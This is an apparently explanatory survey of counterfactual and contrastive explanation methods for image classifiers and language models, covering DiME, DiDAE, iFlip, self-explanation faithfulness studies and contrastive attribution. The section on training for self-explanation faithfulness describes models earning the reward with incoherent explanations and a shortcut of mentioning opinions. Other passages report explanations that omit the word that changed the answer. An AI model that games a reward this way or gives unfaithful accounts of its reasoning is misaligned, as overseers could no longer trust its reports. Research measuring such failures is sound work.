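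On photographs of celebrities, DiME changed the output of a smile classifier in 97.6 per cent of cases and that of a youth classifier in 98.9 per cent. In a smaller test, DiME succeeded in 97.9 per cent of cases, but a version that applied the classifier directly to the noisy images instead of clean ones succeeded in only 19.7 per cent. The repeated denoising requires a lot of computation, and one explanation takes about 1,800 runs of the diffusion model.

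Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, extended the approach to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They estimated the clean image in a single calculation instead of finishing the denoising each time. For ordinary classifiers, the steered diffusion still made tiny changes resembling adversarial examples. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks have more meaningful gradients, so they steered with the gradient of one of these. If it pointed more than 30 degrees away from the gradient of the classifier they wanted to explain, they turned it back to 30 degrees.

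A small enough step in this direction always raises the new class's probability in the classifier under study. But at the 30-degree limit, the part of the step perpendicular to that classifier's gradient comes from the helper and is half as long as the whole step. The picture may therefore show features that affect the helper's prediction but not that of the classifier it is supposed to explain.

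### Editing one concept at a time

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the repeated gradient steps with a single calculation. Its method, DiDAE, uses a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and used as a starting point for other systems, to turn an image into a vector z. A "dictionary" lists directions in the space of these vectors, and each direction ideally corresponds to one concept, such as hair colour. Researchers can fit the directions to labelled attributes or derive them from unlabelled images, for example with a sparse autoencoder, which describes each vector as a combination of a few directions from a large set.

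To edit concept k, DiDAE changes the vector's coefficient cₖ along the direction vₖ:

z′ = z + (c′ₖ − cₖ) · vₖ.

The new value c′ₖ is the highest or lowest that the coefficient takes in a set of real images. A diffusion model then turns z′ into an image. It reuses noise recorded from the original image, which preserves the pose, the layout and other details that the vector does not specify.

To choose between the highest and the lowest value, DiDAE approximates the classifier by a linear function P(z) = w·z + b. Suppose P(z) = −1 and w·vₖ = 0.5. The coefficient of vₖ must then rise by 2 for P to reach zero. If it is now 0.3 and its highest value in real images is 2.8, the edit raises it by 2.5, which is enough. The approximation can be wrong, so the real classifier still has to classify the finished picture.

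Bender, Kunz and colleagues compared DiDAE with other methods on three datasets, each with a shortcut in its training images. In the synthetic "Square" images, the brightness of a small square determines the class, but the background's brightness matches it in 98 per cent of the training images. In the face photographs, blond hair is linked to sex in the same percentage of images. In the tissue images, tumour and healthy samples always come from different hospitals.

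Their main measure, Gain, measures how much the counterfactuals help to repair a classifier that relies on the shortcut. A "teacher" with access to the correct answers discards the counterfactuals that change the relevant feature, such as the tumour. The rest, which change only the shortcut, go into the training data with their original labels, and the classifier trains on them. Gain is the percentage by which this training reduces the classifier's errors on balanced test images. If accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent, for example, Gain is 50.

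The table includes FastDiME, a faster version of DiME, and SCE, which *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced. Speeds are in counterfactuals per second on one A100 graphics processor.

| Method | Square: Gain | Speed | Faces: Gain | Speed | Tissue: Gain | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 69.1 | 0.03 | 16.0 | 0.02 | −3.9 | 0.02 |
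| FastDiME | 66.3 | 2.4 | 13.1 | 1.5 | 15.3 | 0.43 |
| SCE | 90.6 | 0.02 | 23.4 | 0.02 | 22.2 | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 77.0 | 47.8 | 35.5 | 14.3 | 35.0 | 0.35 |

DiDAE is about 17 times as fast as SCE on tissue and about 2,400 times as fast on Square. It also has a higher Gain on tissue, but this difference is uncertain because DiDAE's result had a standard deviation of 10 points over four runs and SCE ran only once.

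On faces, SCE's counterfactuals changed the output of both the classifier and a separately trained copy in 96.5 per cent of cases, compared with 58.9 per cent for DiDAE's. Bender, Kunz and colleagues attribute part of SCE's success to masks and textures that it paints over faces, which affect both networks without showing a recognisable concept. DiDAE's edits look more like retouched photographs, but the classifier relies on both hair colour and sex. Changing one leaves the other as evidence for the original class, so the output changes only about half the time.

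### Rewriting a text until its label changes

For text, a language model can supply the realistic alternatives. MiCE, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2021, first trains a language model to fill gaps in a text, given the text's label. It then uses the classifier's gradients to find the most influential words, masks them and has the language model fill the gaps for the desired label. In "a dull but well-acted film", it might mask "dull" and try "slow", "quiet" and "gripping". The classifier scores each version, and MiCE searches for the smallest share of words it can mask and still change the predicted label.

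Newer methods often prompt a large language model to rewrite the text directly, but a single attempt often fails to change the label. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents iFlip, which revises failed attempts using feedback. A language model proposes an edit, and the classifier labels it. If the label is not the intended one, the language model receives the failed edit with feedback and revises it. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of important words from an attribution method, or a critique written by the language model itself. The loop ends when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds or at the first successful edit, since further revisions sometimes undo the success.

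Wang and colleagues tested iFlip on film reviews, news articles and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. For each pair, the classifier decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, and iFlip edits one of the two sentences. They compared iFlip with three baselines. FIZLE prompts a language model for a minimal edit, CGG also tells the model which words are most important, and Causal What-Ifs has the model reflect on its edits and revise them. The table shows the percentage of edits by a 7-billion-parameter model that changed the label given by BERT, an older language network.

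| Method | Reviews | News | SNLI premise | SNLI hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 58.5 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 40.4 |
| CGG | 88.5 | 51.0 | 16.9 | 25.3 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 89.0 | 40.0 | 41.3 | 48.7 |
| iFlip, no feedback | 96.4 | 74.2 | 50.8 | 77.8 |
| iFlip, confidence | 96.4 | 78.4 | 66.0 | 82.6 |
| iFlip, written critique | 98.4 | 73.5 | 63.8 | 77.0 |

Even without feedback, iFlip beats every baseline, so most of the improvement comes from trying again and stopping at the first success. Feedback helps mainly with SNLI premises.

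With a model ten times as large and all three kinds of feedback, iFlip changed the label of every review and of 97.5 per cent of the news articles. But its edited articles were less similar to the originals than FIZLE's, averaging 0.460 compared with 0.707 on a scale where identical texts score 1. Turning a political report into a sports report takes a lot of rewriting, and a reader can learn little from the result about which words mattered. Three people who rated edits of ten news articles preferred iFlip to FIZLE and CGG, but they rated how satisfying the explanations were, not how faithful.

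### Separating the generator's knowledge from the classifier's

A generator trained on faces learns which hair, make-up and facial features tend to occur together. When it is used to produce a face that the classifier won't label blond, it may change several of these features, even if the classifier responds only to hair. The result is realistic and valid, but a viewer can't tell which changes were needed to change the label. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that a generator can make explanations plausible without making them faithful, and that checking whether the label changes can't reveal this problem.

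In the example with two pixels, 3x₁ − x₂ − 1 and x₁ + x₂ − 1 agree on every real photograph, but the difference between them matters when a new camera produces photographs with unequal pixels. Shortcuts fail in the same way, for instance when a tumour classifier that has learned to recognise the hospital is applied to samples from a new one.

Augustin and colleagues reduce the generator's influence by using a diffusion model trained without class labels, so the classifier has to introduce the features of the new class. DiME's diffusion model is also trained without labels. Such a model can't generate a typical member of the new class on request, but it still learns which features occur together.

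Altmeyer and colleagues remove the generator altogether. Their method, ECCCo, searches for an input that minimises

classification loss + λ₁ · distance − λ₂ · (target logit) + λ₃ · uncertainty,

where the last term penalises inputs for which several labels remain likely. The idea is that inputs with a high target logit show what the classifier itself has learned about the class. To measure faithfulness, they generate such inputs from the classifier, starting from random values, and compute how far a counterfactual is from them on average. The measure favours ECCCo, since both rely on the target logit.

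On Californian housing data, ECCCo's average distance was 3.69 for a group of ordinary networks, compared with 3.96 for the method that uses a generative model. With classifiers that had also learned to generate realistic data, the two methods were nearly equal, at 1.40 and 1.39. On handwritten digits, they differed only slightly for one network, at 0.243 and 0.248, and not at all for another. ECCCo's digits were also less realistic. So far, ECCCo's approach works better for tables than for images.

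Planted shortcuts offer a more direct test. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues added a mark resembling a copyright tag to face photographs so that it correlated with smiling. DiME changed the classifier's output for 88.5 per cent of these images, but only 12.4 per cent of the successful counterfactuals also changed the output of a second network trained to imitate the classifier. The diffusion model had therefore not prevented adversarial changes. On Square, where the classifier had learned to rely on the background, DiME scored zero on a measure of how often counterfactuals change the background.

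SCE did much better in both tests. It trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradients, which keeps it from exploiting small irregularities. It also restores parts of the image that don't need to change and prevents a second counterfactual from repeating the first one's changes. All its successful counterfactuals for the marked faces also worked on the second network. On Square, SCE changed the background about as often as the classifier relied on it. Without the smoother copy, SCE changed the classifier's output for only 2 per cent of the Square images.

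Both groups also report high Gains for their methods, but Gain is weaker evidence of faithfulness. A picture of the same square on a different background, with the correct label, would help retrain the classifier whether or not it explained anything. Gain also depends on the experimental set-up. DiME's Gain on Square was 9.3 in the 2025 experiments and 69.1 in the 2026 experiments.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues come closer to a controlled experiment by using DiDAE to test a dictionary's directions one at a time. They planted a shortcut in a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, making it associate jets of water with fireboats. DiDAE then searched a public dictionary of 6,144 directions. It counted an edit only if the finished picture changed the real classifier's output and the intended coefficient, as measured with the foundation model, had moved the right way. The water-jet direction ranked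 first, with 92 such edits. Another direction looked almost as important in the linear approximation, which predicted that 309 edits would change the output, but only 4 met both conditions.

The same procedure found a shortcut that nobody had planted in a classifier for freight and passenger cars on railways, which responded to a view along the tracks. Retraining on these counterfactuals raised the classifier's average accuracy across groups from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent. The edits isolated this shortcut less cleanly, because many of them recomposed the whole scene instead of adding rails. Checking that one coefficient changed doesn't show that everything else stayed the same. The search also can't find a shortcut for which the dictionary has no direction.

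The objection also applies to text. A language model can completely rewrite an article as a sports report, which would change the output of almost any competent news classifier. Wang and colleagues compared feedback that named randomly chosen words with feedback that named the words ranked highest by SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values. The random words led to more successful edits of SNLI premises, 67.2 against 58.7 per cent, and the other results differed by less than one percentage point. Across the attribution methods, however, naming highly ranked words instead of the lowest-ranked ones reduced the amount of editing by 11 per cent and changed slightly more labels. Still, iFlip can change a label without information about which words the classifier relies on, so its success rate does not measure faithfulness.

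## Counterfactuals that a language model gives about itself

A language model can also propose a counterfactual for its own answer, without a search algorithm or an external text editor. The model first answers a question about an input. The experimenters then ask it to edit the input so that its answer would be different. They give the edited input to the same model in a new conversation that contains neither the first answer nor the request for an edit. The edit is valid if the model now gives the intended answer.

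*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) includes an example in which Llama 3.1 70B solves a maths problem. Someone puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, then adds enough brownies to triple the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and enough gummy worms to double the total. The model correctly gave the final weight as 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and the model answered 26 when given that problem in a fresh context.

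If the earlier conversation is still present, the model's context includes the answer the edit was supposed to produce, and the model may simply repeat it. On 250 maths problems, 86 per cent of the edits by Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, looked valid with the earlier conversation present, but none did in a fresh context. The earlier conversation can also lower measured validity. For a DeepSeek reasoning model on film reviews, validity was 92 per cent in a fresh context and 54 per cent with the earlier conversation present.

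### Edits that overshoot and edits that fall short

A valid edit may still be much larger than necessary. With ordinary text, nobody can try every possible edit to find the smallest. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, therefore built three tasks with so few possible inputs that they could run each model on all of them:

- whether a person earns more than $50,000, given their age and education (1,920 inputs)
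- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 inputs)
- whether a patient has heart disease, given their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 inputs)

The nearest input with the other answer is the minimal counterfactual. The distance between two inputs is the average change per feature, as a fraction of that feature's range:

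d(x, x′) = (1/p) Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ,

where p is the number of features. In one case, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 70B had put a house with 8,000 square feet, one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors above the price threshold. To bring it below, the model proposed 2,000 square feet, two bathrooms and two floors. The ranges are 9,500 square feet, three bathrooms and three floors, so the distance is (0.63 + 0 + 0.67 + 0.33)/4 = 0.41. If a reduction to 6,500 square feet had been enough, the minimal distance would be 0.04 and the edit's excess distance 0.37.

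Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. A plain request asked for an edit that would change the answer, and a second request asked for the smallest such edit and explained how to compute the distance. The table gives averages over the seven models, and excess distance is calculated only for valid edits.

| Task | Plain request: valid | Excess distance | Smallest edit: valid | Excess distance |
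|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When given the plain request, models usually made larger changes than necessary. All of o3's edits were valid, but in 46 per cent of the cases where it had to move a house above the threshold, it chose the largest house available, with the maximum number of every kind of room and floor. Anyone who knows that bigger houses cost more could safely guess such an edit, and it shows almost nothing about where the model's answer changes.

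When asked for the smallest edit, models usually made a change too small to cross the decision boundary. Even o3 crossed it in only 50, 40 and 32 per cent of cases on the three tasks. The valid edits had a small excess distance largely because the original inputs were close to the boundary. On average, models found a minimal counterfactual in 3 per cent of cases with the plain request and 15 per cent when asked for the smallest edit.

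The trade-off persisted when Mayne and colleagues reworded the requests, changed the distance measure or made the models' outputs more random. The newest model they tested dates from April 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

### Edits to reviews and sentence pairs

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on free text. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Each model then had to edit the text as little as possible so that its own answer would change.

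Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models succeeded much more often. On reviews, the smallest Llama model changed its answer in 3 per cent of cases and the largest in 82 per cent, compared with 17 and 94 per cent for Qwen. Across all settings, the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its success. However, their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and much of the improvement that Kalyvas and colleagues found was among smaller models.

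In one variant, the model first listed the words responsible for its answer and then edited only those. For the three Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters, this restriction kept the edits closer to the original on both tasks but made them less likely to change the answer. For the 32-billion-parameter model on reviews, the success rate fell from 92 to 82 per cent. Across the 20 combinations of model and task, however, the rate rose in 11 and fell in 9.

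Both studies found that large models can usually edit an input so that their own answer changes, and that keeping the edits small can make them fail more often. The trade-off is much weaker for text, probably because a small edit to a review can have a large effect. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes one word and moves the review far across the decision boundary. To make a small edit to a table of numbers, a model has to identify where on a scale its answer changes. Kalyvas and colleagues also could not determine the smallest possible edit, so they measured how much of the text stayed the same.

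### Adding a word and checking the explanation

People more often ask a model for its reasons than for an edited input. Atanasova and colleagues introduced a test of these stated reasons in 2023. The tester adds a word or phrase to the input, runs the model again in a fresh context, and checks whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation mentions the addition.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, give two examples with Qwen 2.5 72B. In the first, the model had to judge whether a text about a teacher telling her students to be quiet in a museum implies or contradicts the statement that she wants them to enjoy the trip. It answered that the text does neither. When "enjoy" was changed to "exultantly enjoy", the model answered that the text contradicts the statement, and its explanation mentioned the added word. In the second, a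 man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the model was unsure whether the man was outdoors. When the building was described as "greyish", the model concluded that he was, with a probability of 94 per cent, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

The original test counts how often explanations mention the additions that changed the answer. A model could get a perfect score by repeating its whole input in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore use the Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an addition changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose 100 additions give these counts.

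| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | a = 8 | b = 2 |
| Answer unchanged | c = 12 | d = 78 |

The correlation is

Phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) = (624 − 24) / √(10 · 90 · 20 · 80) = 600/1,200 = 0.5.

The original test uses only the top row and gives 80 per cent. If the explanations mentioned half the additions at random, the counts would be 5, 5, 45 and 45. The original test would still give 50 per cent, but the Phi-CCT would be zero.

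The Phi-CCT also depends on how often additions change the answer. Suppose 90 additions changed it and 90 did not, with the same rates of mention in each row as before. The counts would be 72, 18, 12 and 78, and the Phi-CCT would rise to 0.67. On one dataset, only 1.4 per cent of the additions actually changed Qwen's answer. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a second measure that doesn't depend on how often the answer changes and that accounts for longer explanations mentioning more words. They tested 75 models, and larger models within a family did better on all their measures.

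Most random insertions sound odd, so Siegel and colleagues kept only the most natural-sounding 5 per cent. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) criticises random insertions as often irrelevant and takes its counterfactuals from real data instead. It finds that self-explanations help predict a model's behaviour. The random-insertion test also checks only whether an explanation mentions the added word, so an explanation can pass while giving a false account of the word's effect.

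### Training models to mention what changed their answers

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) turned this test into a reward in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. An explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an addition that changed the answer or omits one that did not, and 0 otherwise. The model writes 16 explanations for each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Half the additions in the data changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentions them averages 0.5.

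Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B were trained separately on two kinds of added text, a random word and an opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." The table shows the Phi-CCT before and after training, on unseen questions from the training datasets and on two new datasets.

| Model and addition | Same datasets: before | After | New datasets: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
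| Llama, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The gains carried over to new datasets for opinions but hardly at all for random words. This may be because opinions, unlike random words, recommend an answer. If an opinion changes the model's answer, the new answer is probably the recommended one, so the model can do well with the shortcut of mentioning the opinion whenever its answer matches the recommendation.

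Training on one kind of addition did little to improve scores on the other. The largest gain on the original datasets was in Llama's score on random words, which rose from 0.05 to 0.18 after training on opinions. Cheah and colleagues describe this as transfer from random words to opinions, but their results table shows the reverse.

Before training, Cheah and colleagues determined which additions changed the model's answer, and they did not update these labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the model's answers drifting towards the old labels. An explanation also doesn't have to make sense to earn the reward. In one example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions. Adding the word "tutorially" to one of the options changed the model's answer to the option about making sure the directions were accurate. The trained model's explanation contained the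 added word and earned the full reward, despite its claim that Remy would not worry about accuracy.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models on examples instead of rewards. They masked each word of a text in turn to find the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. They then trained the model to name this word, mask it, or replace it so that the answer would change. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the share of one-word replacements that changed its answer rose from 30 to 60 per cent on the sentiment of tweets, but fell from 24 to 19 per cent on sentence pairs. Training on one form of explanation also tended to improve the others. For example, a model trained to name influential words became better at replacing them.

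### Answering without the image or the text

Models that accept both images and text allow a test that involves no editing. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten such models both inputs and asked what they would have answered from the image alone and from the text alone. They then removed one input at a time and compared the models' actual answers with their predictions.

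In one task, the models named a film's genres from its poster and a plot summary. Their predictions implied that, for 49 per cent of films, they would have given the same answer from the summary alone but not from the poster alone. This was true for only 26 per cent. For 14 per cent of films, they predicted that neither input alone would give the same answer, but this was true for 38 per cent.

In the reverse test, the models saw only one input and predicted what they would answer if they also received the other. The table shows the median share of cases in which they predicted a different answer and in which the answer actually changed. In the driving task, the two inputs were different sets of camera views. In the two maths tasks, the image and the text carried the same information.

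| Task | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Symmetry of a function | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow through a network | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions | 1.8% | 28.7% |

The actual rate was higher than the predicted one in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and available input, and equal in the other two. Asking for predictions changed some answers, but the gap remained when Javadov and colleagues used the same prompt for both answers. The prompt had told the models that they could repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing. For two models, removing this hint raised the median predicted rate on films from 10 to 32 per cent, still well below the actual rate.

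This comparison exaggerates the models' ignorance, because a model has no access to the contents of an unseen poster. If a model assigns a 40 per cent probability to keeping its current answer and 20 per cent to each of three others, its best guess is its current answer, even though it assigns a 60 per cent probability to a change.

One way to avoid this problem is to ask the model a separate question, only whether the available input is enough to settle the answer. When models said it was not, their answers on film genres later changed in a median of 78 per cent of cases. But they said so in only 14 per cent of the cases in which the answer later changed.

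### Poor self-knowledge or poor editing

A model may produce an invalid edit because it can't predict its own answers, or because it writes the edit badly. The jelly-bean edit failed partly because it was badly written. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have made the correct answer 25, but the model wrote a problem whose correct answer was 22. This failure is weak evidence of whether the model could have predicted its own answer to a well-made problem.

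The tasks of Mayne and colleagues require little writing, because a model only has to choose two to four values from given ranges. Judging distance wasn't the obstacle for the strongest model, o3. It identified the closest of four houses in all 1,000 trials, yet 60 per cent of its smallest edits to house descriptions were invalid. Unstable answers don't explain the failures either, because 91 per cent of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid edits remained invalid under all 50 wordings of the income question that Mayne and colleagues tried.

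The likely weak point is therefore self-prediction. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces on house prices and found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answers. It reasoned about what makes houses expensive and often treated the boundary as some other model's. Telling the model to predict its own answer for at least five candidate edits raised validity only from 21 to 23 per cent. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. The results with missing images and text also suggest poor self-prediction, because those models had nothing to edit.

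A model may also have relevant information that its explanations leave out. In another experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to say whether an added word had changed its answer. The correlation between its replies and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55 on unseen questions from the same datasets, but models trained this way still failed to mention such words when they explained their answers. The correlation on new datasets was 0.12, no better than the 0.14 before training, so the model may have learned which words tend to matter in the training datasets, which an outside observer could learn too.

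Valid edits are equally ambiguous evidence of self-knowledge. In the basic version of the experiment by Kalyvas and colleagues, the request for an edit refers to "the classifier" and doesn't tell the model that the label was its own. Keeping the model's first answer in the conversation raised the success rate by less than four percentage points on average. Much of the success may therefore come from general knowledge of what makes a review positive. Isolating self-knowledge would require testing whether a model predicts its own answers better than another, equally capable model predicts them.

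## Explaining why a model chose one output rather than another

One can also leave the input unchanged and explain why the model preferred its output, the target, to a particular alternative, the foil. The methods in this section mostly take an ordinary attribution method and change only the quantity that it divides among the features. Instead of the target's logit, they attribute the difference

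Δ = z_target − z_foil.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by making each probability proportional to e raised to its logit. The logit difference Δ is therefore the natural logarithm of the target's probability divided by the foil's, so a Δ of 1 means the target is about 2.7 times as likely as the foil. Anything that raises both logits equally leaves this ratio unchanged and is not part of the explanation.

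### Contrastive gradients and erasure

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied this idea to language models, which choose each word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. They adapted several attribution methods. Gradient × input multiplies the vector xᵢ of each input word by the gradient of the logit with respect to that vector. Its contrastive form is

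Sᵢ = ∇ₓᵢ(z_target − z_foil) · xᵢ.

Erasure replaces the word's vector with zeros and measures how far the logit falls. If x₋ᵢ is the input without word i, the contrastive form is

Sᵢ = [z_target(x) − z_target(x₋ᵢ)] − [z_foil(x) − z_foil(x₋ᵢ)].

In both cases, as with Shapley values and integrated gradients, the contrastive score is the ordinary score for the target minus the ordinary score for the foil. Erasure directly measures the effect of removing a word, but it requires an extra run of the model for each word.

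Yin and Neubig's main example is "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". The table uses invented numbers that follow the pattern they describe.

| Erased word | Fall in "barking" | Fall in "crying" | Fall in "walking" | Score against "crying" | Score against "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| stop | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

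Ordinary erasure ranks "from" as the most important word because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing". "Barking", "crying" and "walking" all have that ending, so "from" cannot explain the choice between them. "Dog" favours "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favours "barking" over "walking", since people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

A word can influence the prediction even if its contrastive score is zero. With "bark" as the foil, erasing "from" might lower the target's logit by 6 and leave the foil's unchanged, giving a score of 6. A positive score is also ambiguous by itself. The score of 2.5 for "dog" would be the same if the word had no effect on the logit of "barking" and lowered the logit of "crying" by 2.5.

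### Tests on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo

Yin and Neubig tested such explanations on BLiMP, a collection of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. For example, "Many teenagers were helping themselves" is paired with the same sentence ending in "herself", and the word "teenagers" determines which ending is correct. Yin and Neubig wrote rules to find the deciding word and measured how highly each explanation method ranked it. They used the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the deciding word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

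For GPT-2 and the pattern in this example, the measure was 0.50 with ordinary gradient × input and 0.86 with the contrastive form. The ordinary form did worse than random scores, which reached 0.74. The contrastive form did better than the ordinary form on 7 of the 11 patterns in the results. In the other four, the deciding word almost always came directly before the predicted word, where ordinary gradient × input tends to put its highest score anyway.

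The advantage depended on the model and the method. On GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters, contrastive gradient × input did better on only 3 of the 11 patterns. Contrastive erasure did better on 9 of 11 for both models. The test also assumes that a model relies on the word a grammarian would point to, which may not be true.

Yin and Neubig then tested simulatability by asking ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two candidate next words GPT-2 had given the higher probability. The students saw the input and, in most cases, an explanation. The word pairs were easy to confuse, and GPT-2 was right in half the cases, so participants could not succeed by just choosing the correct word. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses in 4,000 judgements.

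| Explanation | All cases | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 |
| Gradient × input | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 |
| Erasure | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 |

Participants made 13 more correct guesses in 800 judgements with contrastive gradient × input than with the ordinary form. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and between word pairs, the estimated gain from contrastive explanations was 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.050), a small and barely significant effect. When GPT-2 was wrong, participants did about as well as chance, whatever explanation they saw. Both language models tested are also several generations old.

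### Removing what two classes share

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, work with the hidden representation h, the list of numbers that a classifier computes just before its final layer. The final layer multiplies h by a list of weights w for each class to get that class's logit. The difference between two logits is therefore u · h, where u = w_target − w_foil. Jacovi and colleagues project h onto the direction of u:

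C(h) = (u · h / u · u) · u.

Suppose the weights are (2, 1) for "dentist" and (0, 1) for "surgeon", and h is (3, 5). The logits are then 11 and 5. The difference between the weights, u, is (2, 0). Projecting h onto u gives (3, 0), which changes the logits to 6 and 0, so their difference is still 6. The projection removes the second number in h, which had added 5 to both logits and might reflect a medical background in general.

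One method tests which words or concepts led a model to choose one class over another. It masks a word, or removes a concept from the model's hidden representation h, and measures how the target's share of the two classes' combined probability changes. To remove a concept such as gender, it deletes the directions in h from which a linear classifier could recover it. Nonlinear traces of the concept may remain, and an unchanged share shows only that the final layer did not use the concept. When tested on a model trained on texts with planted words that separated particular classes, the method found those words.

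When the method was applied to a model that classifies short biographies into 27 professions, gender mattered most in the choice of "paralegal" rather than "attorney". Removing gender changed the target's share by 0.80. In the data, 9 per cent of paralegals and 62 per cent of attorneys are men. The next largest effect was 0.23, for "professor" and "teacher".

Another experiment used sentence pairs like those in SNLI. Models trained on such pairs often answer that the premise implies the hypothesis when the two have most of their words in common. Removing information about this overlap changed the share by 0.43 when the foil was "neither" and by 0.01 when it was "contradicts". An ordinary explanation might have listed overlap as important without showing that its effect depended on the foil.

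Ordinary explanations may implicitly compare an output with a particular alternative, or foil. When Jacovi and colleagues looked for the words behind several of the model's errors, the ordinary method usually picked the same words as the contrastive method picked for one of the two possible foils. That foil was often the correct answer.

### Choosing the foil

When a model makes a mistake, the correct answer is a natural foil. In other cases, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes the choice of foil as non-trivial, and a poor choice can hide the features the model relied on. In the biographies, masking names and pronouns lowered the share of "paralegal" against "attorney" by an average of 10.5 percentage points, but lowered its share against "surgeon" by only 0.03 points. An auditor who compared paralegals with surgeons would have found almost no sign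 that the model relied on these words.

One can also combine several foils. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, point out that features important for one class may be important for others too. They subtract the explanations of all the other classes, weighted by how likely the model considers each one. If the target has a probability of 0.6 and two other classes have 0.3 and 0.1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. For methods based on gradients, the same result follows from explaining the target's probability instead of its logit, because

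∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t) · (∇z_t − Σ αₛ∇zₛ), with αₛ = pₛ/(1 − p_t),

where the sum runs over all classes s other than the target t. The factor in front, 0.24 in this example, rescales every feature's score equally. Someone who attributes a probability is therefore already using a contrastive method, perhaps without intending to.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments. They used photographs of birds for which the network gave the second most likely species a probability above 0.1. On average, this species had a 0.29 share of the top two species' combined probability. They then blurred everything except the regions that an explanation marked as favouring the second species. Its share rose to 0.46 with GradCAM, a method that makes heat maps from the gradients at a late layer, and to 0.76 with the weighted contrastive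 version of GradCAM.

Subtracting the plain average of the other classes barely changed how the heat maps looked, because most of those classes were unlikely predictions to begin with. Subtracting only the runner-up gave clear maps, but the maps for the top two species were exact inverses of each other. The weighted version includes a third species where it matters. Eriksson and colleagues confirmed the main numerical results, but found an error in one of the original equations and could not reproduce the look of the original heat maps.

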